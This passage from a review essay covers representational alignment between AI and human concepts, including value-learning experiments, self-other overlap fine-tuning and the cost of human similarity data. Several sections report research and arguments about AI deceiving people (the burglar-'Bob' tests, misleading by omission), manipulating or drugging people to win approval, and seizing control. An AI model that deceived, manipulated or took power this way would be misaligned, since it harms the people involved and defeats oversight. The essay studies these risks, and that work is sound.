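The experiment used simulated walkers in small mazes with the same structure. When a walker didn't know about the shortcuts and preferred the place they led to, the standard method gave high confidence to the wrong preference, while the joint method identified the right one. Rane and colleagues then showed the routes to 100 people. In this case 70% of them worked out the walker's preference, compared with at least 98% in each of the other three cases. People's answers correlated at 0.97 with the joint method and 0.76 with the standard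 one, but these correlations are weak evidence because they cover only four cases. The joint method also only had to consider one possible misunderstanding, which the researchers had written in by hand.

How much harm could the wrong map do? Rane and colleagues cite a bound on how much worse a learner can perform if it ignores the person's simplified map:

$$\text{gap} \le \frac{\gamma\,|R|_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\max_{s,a}\lVert T(\cdot \mid s,a) - \tilde{T}(\cdot \mid s,a)\rVert_1$$

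Here $\gamma$ is the value of a reward one step later relative to the same reward now, and the last factor is the largest mismatch between the two maps for any situation $s$ and action $a$. With a mismatch of 0.01, the loss could reach 9% of the largest possible total reward if $\gamma$ is 0.9, and 99% if $\gamma$ is 0.99. Small misunderstandings can therefore cause large losses when people plan far ahead, though the bound describes the worst case.

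This supports *modelling* people's concepts more than sharing them. An observer that also believed the building was locked would infer Alice's preference correctly, but it couldn't tell her about the shortcut. In the earlier notation, a good estimate $\hat{w}_t$ is enough, and the system's own $v_t$ can be better informed. The system's concepts must still overlap somewhat with people's, since a system with no counterpart to "locked building" can't include that idea in its model of Alice.

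Even a correct reward function may leave out much of what people value. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) argues that such a function reduces a hierarchy of values to a single scale. If Alice goes to the bakery because a friend runs it, she may stop going when the friend leaves. A system that has learned only how rewarding the bakery is for her, not her reason for going, would not predict this.

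### Fifty actions, ten values

*Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023) tested whether human-like representations help a system learn what people value. The researchers wrote short descriptions of 50 actions, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper or refusing to pay for a taxi ride. One group of 200 people rated how similar pairs of actions were, and another 200 rated the actions from 0 to 100 on one of ten qualities, including morality, honesty and compassion.

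A simple learner then tried actions and received people's ratings as its reward. To guess the value of an action it hadn't tried, it relied on a fixed table of similarities from one of 20 language models. In simplified form, with one known action $p$ and a new action $g$, the guess is

$$\hat{y}_g = k(g,p)\,y_p$$

where $k$ is the similarity between the actions and $y_p$ is the known action's score above or below neutral. Say that stealing the quarter scored −40. A learner that gives it a similarity of 0.8 to refusing to pay for the taxi predicts −32 for the taxi and avoids it. A learner that puts the similarity at 0.1 predicts −4, and may well try it.

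The learner had 1,000 turns with half the actions, then chose among the other half without feedback. The table shows the correlation between how closely the language models matched human similarity ratings and the learner's results. A bad choice is an action that people rated below 50.

| Quality | Score while learning | Bad choices while learning | Score on new actions | Bad choices on new actions |
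|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.63 | −0.69 |
| Compassion | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.53 | −0.56 |
| Fairness | 0.15 | −0.18 | 0.35 | −0.34 |
| Honesty | 0.08 | −0.12 | 0.41 | −0.29 |
| Difficulty | 0.13 | −0.17 | −0.24 | 0.22 |

Learners with more human-like similarities did clearly better on new actions, except when they had to predict how difficult an action was, perhaps because people differ so much in what they find hard. During learning, however, these learners made *more* bad choices for morality, compassion, integrity and loyalty. Wynn and colleagues explain that these were mostly actions rated just under 50, and that the same learners made far fewer very bad choices. So the evidence for better generalisation is stronger than the evidence for safer trial and error.

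Better language models might have more human-like similarities as well as other advantages, and those other advantages could explain the result. To address this, Wynn and colleagues gradually moved each model's similarities towards the human ones, and the learners improved on every measure. This is close to what an alignment loss would do. But two actions can seem alike to people partly because both are wrong, in which case the human similarities already contain some information about which actions are wrong. Matching human similarities between animals or objects, such as lions and banjos, might help much less.

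Nine chat models also played a written version of the game. They made almost no immoral choices, and their scores correlated at only 0.1 with how closely they matched human similarity judgments. Wynn and colleagues attribute this to the models' extensive training on human preferences. The task was so easy for chat models that they had little to gain from more human-like representations.

### Knowing what people value, and caring about it

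A system can represent exactly what people value and still pursue something else. The learner in that experiment sought high ratings because the researchers made ratings its reward. If they had reversed the reward, the same similarities would have helped it find the worst actions about as efficiently.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give the best-known version of this worry in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Developers can't directly give an AI the wish to help people, so they reward behaviour that looks helpful, which many different motives can produce. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* describes an AI that learns to win people's approval and later, with more power, drugs them so that they express happiness. It may understand that this isn't what people wanted. In the book's analogy, what such a system wants differs from human flourishing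 as sucralose, a calorie-free sweetener, differs from sugar.

In this argument, a superintelligent system with strange motives could take control and reshape the world to suit them, and the result would be worthless to us. Getting most of human values right might not be enough. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on the book's website, describes an AI with every human value except a liking for novelty, which repeats the same "best" day forever. Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect this particular outcome, but the example is relevant to any alignment score because, as an earlier section showed, representations can score 0.99 on CKA and still completely lose the distinction between dangerous and harmless.

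Children usually come to care about the rules that adults teach them. In *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals*, the blogger Scott Alexander asks why an AI wouldn't do the same. Yudkowsky answers that several things would go wrong at once, so it wouldn't save us even if three of them went as they do in children.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who was about to start a job at Anthropic, replied to the book in November 2025 with *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (Carlsmith, 2025). He points out that language models learn concepts such as honesty and helpfulness from human text before developers start shaping their behaviour. Evolution, by contrast, couldn't make our ancestors care about spreading their genes as such, because they had no concept of it. Carlsmith accepts that a model can have a concept without being motivated by it, but he thinks that having the concept early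 makes it more likely to shape the model's motives.

This is probably the best argument that shared representations would help AI systems care about human values as well as understand them. It also supports ordinary pretraining, which already supplies the concepts. Adding an alignment loss would matter mainly where a model's concept of honesty differs from ours.

Carlsmith argues more broadly that a safe AI doesn't have to want what we want. He agrees that a "sovereign" AI, which people would trust to shape the future without correction, would need motives that are almost exactly right. He would rather aim for something closer to a "corrigible" AI, which has imperfect motives but follows instructions and rejects opportunities to go rogue. Its reasons could be quite alien, as long as it rejects those opportunities in the situations it actually meets. Similarly, an image classifier can be reliable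 enough to use even though it doesn't see cats as people do.

Nobody can safely test how a model behaves when it has a real chance of taking control, which is the situation that matters most. A model's good record comes from cases in which it had little chance of doing so, and Carlsmith concedes that alien motives make it harder to predict what it would do with a real one. He is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares that smarter-than-human systems with such motives might turn down power, but he calls relying on this extremely dangerous.

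How well a prohibition works also depends on which cases the model's concept covers. Suppose a model refuses to deceive people, but its concept of deception covers only false statements. If it has some other long-term goal, it can still mislead someone by leaving out an important fact. Carlsmith is right that the model's concept needn't match ours everywhere, but it does have to match in the cases a clever system would look for to get around the prohibition. Carlsmith considers one kind of human-likeness important enough to discuss in a separate essay, *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*.

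### Treating Bob as oneself

Some researchers have tried to change a model's behavior by changing how it represents other people. *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues, 2024) draws on research on empathy. People who have performed extreme acts of altruism show more overlap between their brain responses to their own distress and to other people's, and people with psychopathic traits show less.

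The method gives a model pairs of prompts. In one prompt the model wants to steal an object and has to suggest a room to itself. The other is the same, except that it is about a man called Bob. Fine-tuning then reduces the difference between the model's internal activity on the two prompts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{overlap}} = \frac{1}{d}\,\lVert A(x_{\text{self}}) - A(x_{\text{other}})\rVert^2$$

where $A$ is the output of one attention layer, with $d$ numbers. This has the same form as an alignment loss, but the target comes from the model and involves no human data.

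In the test scenario, the model is in a house with Bob, a burglar. Both want a valuable object, and only the model knows which room it is in. If Bob asks and the model recommends the room with a cheap object, the researchers count the answer as deceptive. The table gives the percentage of deceptive answers.

| Model | Before training | Asked to be honest | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 73.6 | 73.2 | 17.3 |
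| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 100 | 100 | 9.4 |
| CalmeRys, 78 billion | 100 | 100 | 2.7 |

The two larger models lost about 5% of their score on a general test of chat ability, and Mistral, the smallest, lost nothing. In the larger models, the effect also carried over to a story about a treasure hunt, where deception fell from about 100% to zero. Mistral still deceived Bob 99.7% of the time in that story, so it had learned something much narrower than honesty.

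The larger models may not have learned honesty either. A model whose goal is the valuable object would direct itself to the right room, so if it confuses Bob with itself, it will direct him there too. To separate the two explanations, one could have Bob ask for the cheap object. An honest model would send him to it, while a confused one might still name the room with the valuable object. The same confusion would make a model a poor assistant, since it might respond to your request for a coffee by getting one for itself. Carauleanu and colleagues found that the models could identify where Bob believed an object was with at least 95% accuracy. This shows that the models still distinguish Bob's beliefs from their own, but it doesn't test whether they distinguish his wishes from their own.

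The study also lacks a comparison with ordinary fine-tuning on honest answers, which might have worked just as well. Later training could also undo the overlap, because a model benefits from telling itself apart from others. A second experiment partly addresses this concern. Two simple agents moved around a space, and one earned rewards for luring the other to a false goal. With the overlap loss added, this agent behaved much like an honest one even though it was still rewarded for deception. But the loss stayed in place throughout, so the result doesn't show that the change would last once the loss was removed.

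### A design for kindness

Hewson (2024), in *Combining Theory of Mind and Kindness for Self-Supervised Human-AI Alignment*, proposes to supply the missing motive directly. Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe and want. Hewson defines kindness as a drive to maximise the rewards of everyone the system knows, which in simplified form is

$$\max_{a_t}\ \sum_{j} \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{\,k-t} R^{\,j}_k\right]$$

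where $a_t$ is the system's next action and $R^{\,j}_k$ is the reward that person $j$ receives at time $k$.

A language model would first write a reply, then swap the names in the conversation to put itself in the other person's place. It would predict that person's response and how rewarding they would find the exchange. Training would favour replies with a higher predicted reward.

Hewson's design has no experimental results and no method for inferring other people's rewards, both of which he lists among its limitations. For now, it assumes that people's rewards resemble the model's own, which takes for granted much of what value alignment is supposed to achieve. For example, a model that developers had rewarded for long conversations would treat prolonging a conversation as kind to the user.

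Even a model that estimated people's rewards correctly could increase those rewards by changing the people. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Steven Byrnes explores this problem for a hypothetical future AI that learns as the brain does. If the AI's only motive was pleasure in people's pleasure, it might keep everyone on drugs, and if it wanted their approval, it might brainwash them into adoring it.

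Human drives don't usually lead to such extremes. Byrnes suggests that a desire for approval also makes people proud of being honest and helpful, and that this pride could restrain an AI. He is unsure whether this pride would last in an AI too powerful to have a realistic chance of getting caught. People learn to be decent among others of roughly equal power, so we may not learn much about a superintelligence from their example. He would also leave out some human drives, such as pleasure in an enemy's suffering.

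### The price of being understood

To mislead Bob, a system has to keep track of what he doesn't know. A better model of someone's mind is therefore useful for manipulation as well as for help, as Hewson acknowledges. Most of this risk comes from modelling people accurately, which doesn't require human-like representations. But a system that reacts as people do can also test a message on itself before sending it. Hewson's design would use this method to find the kindest reply, and a fraudster's system could use it to find the most persuasive one.

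A system that learns human-like similarities also learns human prejudices. In the formula from the experiment with 50 actions, the more similar two actions are, the more the moral score of one affects the prediction for the other. Suppose people see loitering by teenagers as 0.6 similar to burglary and loitering by pensioners as 0.1 similar. If burglary scores −50, the learner will predict −30 for the teenagers and −5 for the pensioners, though they are doing the same thing. An alignment loss would still be low, because the system's similarities match people's.

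Another problem is deciding whose judgments an AI should learn to match. Wynn and colleagues collected ratings from English-speaking internet users in the United States and averaged 20 ratings for each action and quality. If ten people rate an action at 90 and ten rate it at 10, the average is 50, which none of them chose. Assistants trained on such averages could offer everyone the same compromise, and people who rely on them might gradually start to sort ideas in the same way. None of the experiments described here measured that effect. Wynn and colleagues suggest studying alignment with individuals, which would preserve more variety. However, an assistant that groups things exactly as you do is less likely to challenge you.

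Human-like groupings can be the wrong ones for a task. As a control, Wynn and colleagues replaced the moral ratings with the number of characters in each description. Learners with human similarities then made 72 bad choices in 1,000 turns, compared with 31 for learners whose similarities were based on length. Rating actions by length has no practical use, but a scientist may well want an AI that notices a pattern people have missed.

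### Easier to inspect and correct?

A more modest safety claim is that shared concepts would help people notice and fix a system's mistakes. The evidence is stronger for fixing mistakes than for noticing them. When you correct one action, you expect the system to treat similar actions in the same way, and this works only if it agrees with you about which ones are similar. In the experiment on values, agreement about how the practised actions related to the new ones mattered most. For morality, this agreement correlated at 0.77 with the score on new actions, compared with 0.63 for agreement across all pairs. The robot study in the previous section also supports the claim, because people's preferences were easier to learn after learning from their similarity judgments.

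There is less evidence that shared concepts make a system easier to inspect. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* found that people could understand the features of vision networks more easily when the networks agreed with people's broad similarity judgments, but it compared existing networks. Carlsmith notes that researchers often find recognisable concepts inside language models, but warns that this evidence is subject to serious selection effects. Researchers are more likely to notice and report concepts they recognise.

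In their experiment with simple agents, Carauleanu and colleagues used self-other overlap to detect deception. They compared an agent's internal activity when its partner was in view with its activity when the partner was out of view. With at least 500 rounds of play, this comparison always distinguished the deceptive agent from the honest one. But they had trained only one agent of each kind, and the honest one had no reason to react to its partner. If an agent slowed down to let its partner catch up, its internal activity would also differ when the partner was in view, so this method might flag it as deceptive.

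Even when people can clearly read a concept in a model, they can't tell from that alone why the model is using it. A model's representation of deception may be active because the model is planning a lie, checking someone else's story or summarising a detective novel.

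## What stands in the way of making this a main training objective?

In most experiments so far, researchers adjusted a network already trained on text or pictures. Making human-likeness a main objective would mean applying an alignment loss throughout training, to everything a model learns. Sucholutsky and colleagues end their survey with a list of open problems, including which items to compare, which part of a system to examine, how to treat representations that change, and which people to align with. These problems concern measurement as well as training, but a developer would have to settle all of them before training could start.

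### Many networks fit the same answers

Researchers can't observe a person's representation directly, and they can fit very different networks to the same judgments. Suppose a network encodes $n$ pictures with $p$ units, in a table $X$. After a linear transformation $W$, the similarities between the pictures are

$$S = (XW)(XW)^\top$$

If the network has at least as many units as there are pictures, and no picture's row is a linear combination of the others, we can choose $W$ to produce any similarity table that a set of points can have. A network with 2,000 units could therefore reproduce people's similarities for all 1,854 THINGS pictures exactly, whatever it had learned about them, so the match can only be tested on new pictures.

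Even tests with new pictures often fail to identify the right network. *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* simulated this by using 20 vision networks to predict artificial judgments that one of them had generated. With 100,000 judgments to learn from, the network that had generated them predicted best less than half the time. With 4.2 million, it still came first less than 80% of the time, and adding ten more networks lowered this to about 70%. The problem is harder with real data because none of the candidates is a human brain. A less flexible transformation made the right network easier to identify, but the networks then predicted people's judgments less well.

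Brain recordings might narrow the choice, but they don't agree closely with judgments. *Alignment of visual brain encoding models with individual perceptual similarity judgments* (2026) compared eight people's brain scans with their judgments of how similar 100 pictures were. The similarities between pictures in a person's scans correlated at only 0.146 with that person's judgments. Using a model's predictions of the scans instead raised the correlation to 0.198, perhaps because the predictions are less noisy. Differences between people's brain responses also didn't correspond to differences between their judgments. Eight people make only 28 pairs, so the study could have missed a weak relationship, but a developer can't assume the two kinds of data describe the same target.

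Judgments also depend on the situation. A lemon is like a tennis ball if you are sorting by colour and like an onion if you are putting away the shopping. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) therefore has people choose the odd one out with a further picture as context. It cites work by Nosofsky from 1986, which found that distances can predict judgments very well if each dimension gets a different weight in each context:

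$$d_c(i,j)^2 = \sum_k w_{c,k}\,(x_{ik} - x_{jk})^2$$

Here $x_{ik}$ is item $i$'s position on dimension $k$, and $w_{c,k}$ is how much that dimension counts in context $c$. The two toy networks in the first section differ only in the weight of the household dimension, so each could be right in a different context. A good target would need to include the weights as well as the positions.

### Three million tokens per judgment

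The 4.7 million THINGS judgments cover 0.44% of the 1.06 billion possible triplets. Llama 3 was trained on about three million tokens for every judgment. Choosing one of three items gives at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits of information, so all the judgments together contain less than a megabyte.

The 0.44% makes the shortage look worse than it is. Placing 1,854 objects in a space of 66 dimensions means finding about 122,000 numbers, and there are 38 judgments for each number. *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations* reports that overall predictions had already stopped improving at 1.46 million judgments. The later judgments mainly added detail, raising the number of dimensions from 49 to 66 and improving predictions within categories on seven of eight data sets.

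Collecting judgments for a whole vocabulary might even be affordable. There are about 21 trillion possible triplets of 50,000 concepts, but people would only have to judge enough of them to find each concept's position, and there are only 27 times as many positions as for the THINGS objects. At the same number of judgments per concept, people would have to make 127 million. If each judgment took five seconds and people were paid the $15 an hour that Ying and colleagues offered, the total would be about $2.6 million, a small sum for the companies that train the largest models. This estimate assumes that 66 dimensions would still be enough, which is doubtful for a vocabulary that includes concepts such as "justice" and "mortgage".

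Sentences are the bigger problem. A language model represents words in context, and nobody can collect judgments on every combination of words. One response is to ask only the most useful questions. Heim, Berger and colleagues (2015), in *Active Perceptual Similarity Modeling with Auxiliary Information*, report learning just as effectively with far fewer triplets chosen this way. *Active Ordinal Querying for Tuplewise Similarity Learning* (2019) extends the idea to questions about several objects at once, and chooses them by mutual information. Given several candidate models, the expected gain from a question is

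$$\text{gain} = H(\bar{p}) - \overline{H(p)}$$

where $H$ is the uncertainty, in bits, of a set of probabilities. The first term is the uncertainty after averaging the models' predictions, and the second is the average uncertainty of each model taken separately. If two models both expect people to split evenly three ways, the gain is zero, because the answer can't favour either model. If one is certain that people will leave out the wolf and the other is certain they will leave out the sofa, the gain is 1 bit. Questions like this also help with the hidden target, since they separate models that ordinary questions can't tell apart.

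People can also guide the search themselves, as in a method that Sucholutsky and colleagues describe. A participant repeatedly chooses between versions of something complex, such as a face, and each choice sets the starting point for the next. Under conditions that researchers can check, the chosen versions eventually form a sample from the participant's idea of the category. Researchers don't have to list every possibility in advance, but people still have to make all the choices.

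The cheapest judgments come from other models. AligNet's teacher labelled ten million triplets, and *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) describes how Du and colleagues collected millions of odd-one-out judgments from two AI models in order to study the models themselves. But such labels repeat the labeller's mistakes, as synonym sets do when a model picks its own, and collecting more labels won't correct those mistakes. Fitting the teacher to human judgments first, as the AligNet researchers did, helps most with the kinds of thing people have judged. Active selection won't catch every remaining error, because the candidate models may all be confident in the same wrong answer. Finding those errors takes human answers to randomly chosen questions.

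### Is a whale more like a cow or a salmon?

People in the THINGS study agreed with the most common answer to a triplet about 68% of the time. But when the same person saw a triplet again, after 16 to 20 others, the two answers matched 86% of the time. Some participants may have remembered their first answer, so the second figure is probably too high. Still, the gap suggests that much of what looks like noise in the pooled data is stable disagreement between people.

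In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) tried to count the variants. They asked 1,799 people in the United States questions such as whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin. People gave the same answer to a repeated question 88% of the time. Using a statistical model that allowed for this inconsistency, the researchers grouped the people asked about each word by their answers and estimated that common nouns have at least ten to thirty variants in the population. For animals, the chance that two random people shared a variant ranged from 14% to 70%. People typically guessed that about two-thirds of others would agree with them, even when hardly anyone did.

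Marti and colleagues report 50% agreement between people, ranging from 33% to 62% across words, and conclude that two people are as likely to disagree as to agree. But if a share $p$ of people choose one of two options, two random people give the same answer with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, which is at least a half, so the 33% must measure something other than matching answers. The groups are better evidence, and a second experiment, which asked about features such as whether a seal is graceful, found similar numbers of groups. Even so, two people could know the same things about penguins and differ only in whether they compare animals by habitat or by ancestry.

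People also have a lot in common. *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026) compared the similarity structure of judgments about sentences and found correlations of 0.75 to 0.85 between people, well above those between people and models. A developer could therefore make progress towards a shared target before individual differences became the main source of error.

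Averaging is the usual way to get a shared target, but, as with the moral ratings in the previous section, it can produce one that fits nobody. Suppose half of people compare animals by kind and half by habitat, and rate these distances:

| Pair | By kind | By habitat | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| whale – cow | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| whale – salmon | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| cow – salmon | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The averaged ratings place the whale equally far from the cow and the salmon, although each person thinks it is much closer to one of them. A model that matched the average exactly would have an alignment loss of zero but would match no one's view of the whale. *On the Dangers of Averaging Across Subjects When Using Multidimensional Scaling* warns that a standard spatial model will often fit averaged ratings very well even if it fits no individual's ratings.

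A group's average can be stable even when individuals disagree. In *Food, mammals, & countries*, averages from random halves of the participants agreed closely, with reliabilities of 0.87 to 0.97. In the whale example, any two large groups would also produce nearly the same average. *Characterizing the semantic and form-based similarity spaces of the mental lexicon* found both high consistency for the group and low agreement between individuals.

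People's concepts also vary by culture. *Billions of Sketches Reveal Hidden Cultural Variation in Human Concepts* (Pera, Martino and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2.6 billion drawings of 344 concepts from an online game with players in 236 countries and territories. A typical concept had two recurring forms, such as a slice and a whole pie for pizza. Differences between countries' drawings matched differences in their values, as measured by a large international survey, 32% better than differences between their words did. A target built from text may therefore miss some cultural variation. But players had 20 seconds to draw something a computer would recognise, so the drawings also reflect what is quick to draw. In addition, 41% of the drawings came from the United States.

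*Where Meanings Converge and Diverge* (Wang, Qin and Liu, 2026) compared 196 basic concepts across 81 languages. Relations among social and cultural concepts, such as numbers and colours, were more alike across languages than relations among concepts of nature and movement. This held in both language models that supplied the word embeddings. The overall correlation between two languages was under 0.1, but I wouldn't read much into that number, because the models saw each word in isolation and may represent some languages badly. Wang and colleagues had to drop Javanese because so many of its words had identical embeddings. They predict that human judgments will show the same contrast, but this has not been tested.

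Instead of averaging across people, a model could give each person, like each context, a set of weights on shared dimensions. That takes 66 numbers per person instead of 122,000. Ying and colleagues recommend judging models against the whole spread of human answers and also against individuals, because one person's answers are related to each other. Someone who groups the whale with the salmon will probably group the dolphin with the shark, and a model that draws each answer separately from the population would not reproduce this pattern.

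In *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others*, Takahashi (2026) goes further, arguing that AI should help people understand one another's models of the world without forcing them to agree. In the first section's terms, this means translating between representations instead of making them more alike. An assistant would keep both groupings of the whale and explain each to people who use the other. The proposal is theoretical, but it would preserve differences that might help people notice one another's mistakes.

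### Keeping up with someone who learns

A person's representations change with attention, repetition and time. *Centroid analysis* cites a study of 500 Reddit users in which the same person's words varied in meaning from one topic to another. A system that wants to keep up has to decide how far to trust each new piece of evidence. Suppose it gets one noisy answer $a_t$ a day and moves its estimate a fraction $\eta$ of the way towards it:

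$$\hat{w}_{t+1} = \hat{w}_t + \eta\,(a_t - \hat{w}_t)$$

If $\eta$ is 0.1, the random error in the estimate settles at 23% of the error in a single answer, but the estimate lags ten days behind a person who is changing steadily. Raising $\eta$ to 0.5 cuts the lag to two days but increases the random error to 58%. More evidence per day would ease this trade-off, which is one reason Perszyk wants data from people using agents.

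Storing an estimate outside the network is fairly safe, but changing the network itself after release is harder. Its abilities share parameters, so an update that suits one user can damage an unrelated ability. Preventing this damage is a central problem of continual learning, the study of systems that keep learning without losing what they already know. A common remedy is to mix old examples with new ones.

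Research on representational alignment has so far included little continual learning. In the 2025 and 2026 studies that tested writing and question-asking assistants with people, the researchers finished training before the participants arrived. The assistants could use what someone said within a conversation, but their parameters stayed fixed. Personal weights would avoid the risk to other abilities, since only those weights would change, but they can only stretch or shrink dimensions that the network already has. If a user takes up birdwatching and starts to distinguish birds by their flight, the network may have no dimension for that distinction.

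Perszyk also imagines agents learning from people and spreading their skills across communities. Changes made while learning from one user would then have to reach others, which again raises the question of whose concepts the system should adopt.

### Concepts that people lack

AI systems have already proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and they may have done so partly with concepts that no person has. An alignment loss could discourage such concepts. In the earlier example, the human space has a variance of 9 between animals and objects and 1 between dangerous and harmless. The loss could penalize a model that matches this space perfectly but also has a third direction, with a variance of 4, for something people don't notice.

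| Score | Without the third direction | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Procrustes score | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| Encoding model | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A loss based on CKA or Procrustes distance would push the model to shrink the third direction, unless that direction helped enough with the main task. A loss based on an encoding model wouldn't, but it also wouldn't penalize the stretched distances that many researchers want to correct. One compromise is to apply the Procrustes loss to a reserved part of the layer and leave the rest unconstrained.

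It is unclear how often the conflict arises in practice. Sucholutsky and colleagues cite evidence that models that recognise objects better often match human judgments less well, but AligNet and the neural harmonizer improved both recognition and agreement with human judgments. Those tests used tasks that people do well, such as recognising a dog, where human concepts are a good guide. There is no comparable test in mathematics or biology, where human concepts may limit performance.

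Ying and colleagues would pursue human-likeness only in some subjects. They exempt theorem proving and protein structure prediction, where copying human mistakes could be counterproductive, and consider human-likeness most important for judgments without a correct answer, such as whether a joke is funny. A developer could follow this by setting λ to zero for data on the exempt subjects. But real tasks mix subjects. For example, choosing a drug may depend on both how a protein folds and which side effects a patient would find tolerable.

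Perszyk answers that agents can use unfamiliar methods as long as they perceive things as we do and can teach us what they discover. Teaching would reduce the mismatch by changing people's concepts, which is desirable if the new concept is a good one. To test whether a lesson worked, one could check if people can predict which new items the system will treat as alike. But some concepts might take years to learn, and a system that couldn't use them until people had learned them would lose much of its advantage.

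### Which layer, how much weight, and will it last?

A language model with 80 layers has at least 80 places to apply an alignment loss, and Sucholutsky and colleagues note that comparing every part of two systems is often infeasible. The choice of layer can affect the gain. In the experiments on predicting a vector for the next token, taking the target from a late layer instead of an early one cut the gain from 2.5 points to 1.1.

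A loss at layer 40 also trains only layers 1 to 40, because the training signal travels backwards from where the loss is measured. Later layers can then cancel the change, just as an output layer can make up for a tripled household coordinate, so the model's answers stay the same. Alignment can therefore leave performance almost unchanged, but for the same reason it can fail to affect behaviour. Similarity scores also give little weight to small differences in activity, but Sucholutsky and colleagues point out that a network may rely on these as much as on large ones.

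The weight λ is hard to choose because the balance between the losses can shift during training. Suppose the gradient of the next-token loss is ten times as large as that of the alignment loss at the start, and the same size near the end. With λ at 0.5, the weighted alignment gradient is 5% as large as the next-token gradient at first and 50% as large later. Testing five values of λ at each of four layers takes 20 training runs. That is feasible for a small network but hardly for one of the largest, so developers would have to rely on small experiments.

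Results from small experiments may not carry over to larger or stronger models. Brain-tuning helped larger speech models less, and AligNet barely improved the robustness of SigLIP2, a newer and stronger network. The largest of the language models trained to predict the next token's vector had 9 billion parameters, and its training target contained no human judgments.

Later training could also erase the effect, as contrastive fine-tuning did with the small gain from sets of synonyms. But Studdiford and colleagues found that instruction and preference training usually made models more human-like, so later stages don't necessarily reduce alignment. Long reinforcement learning on checkable answers is the harder case, because it rewards correct answers regardless of how the model represents the problem. Researchers could test what survives by training two identical models with an alignment loss,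 dropping the loss from one before reinforcement learning, and comparing both with new human judgments at the end.
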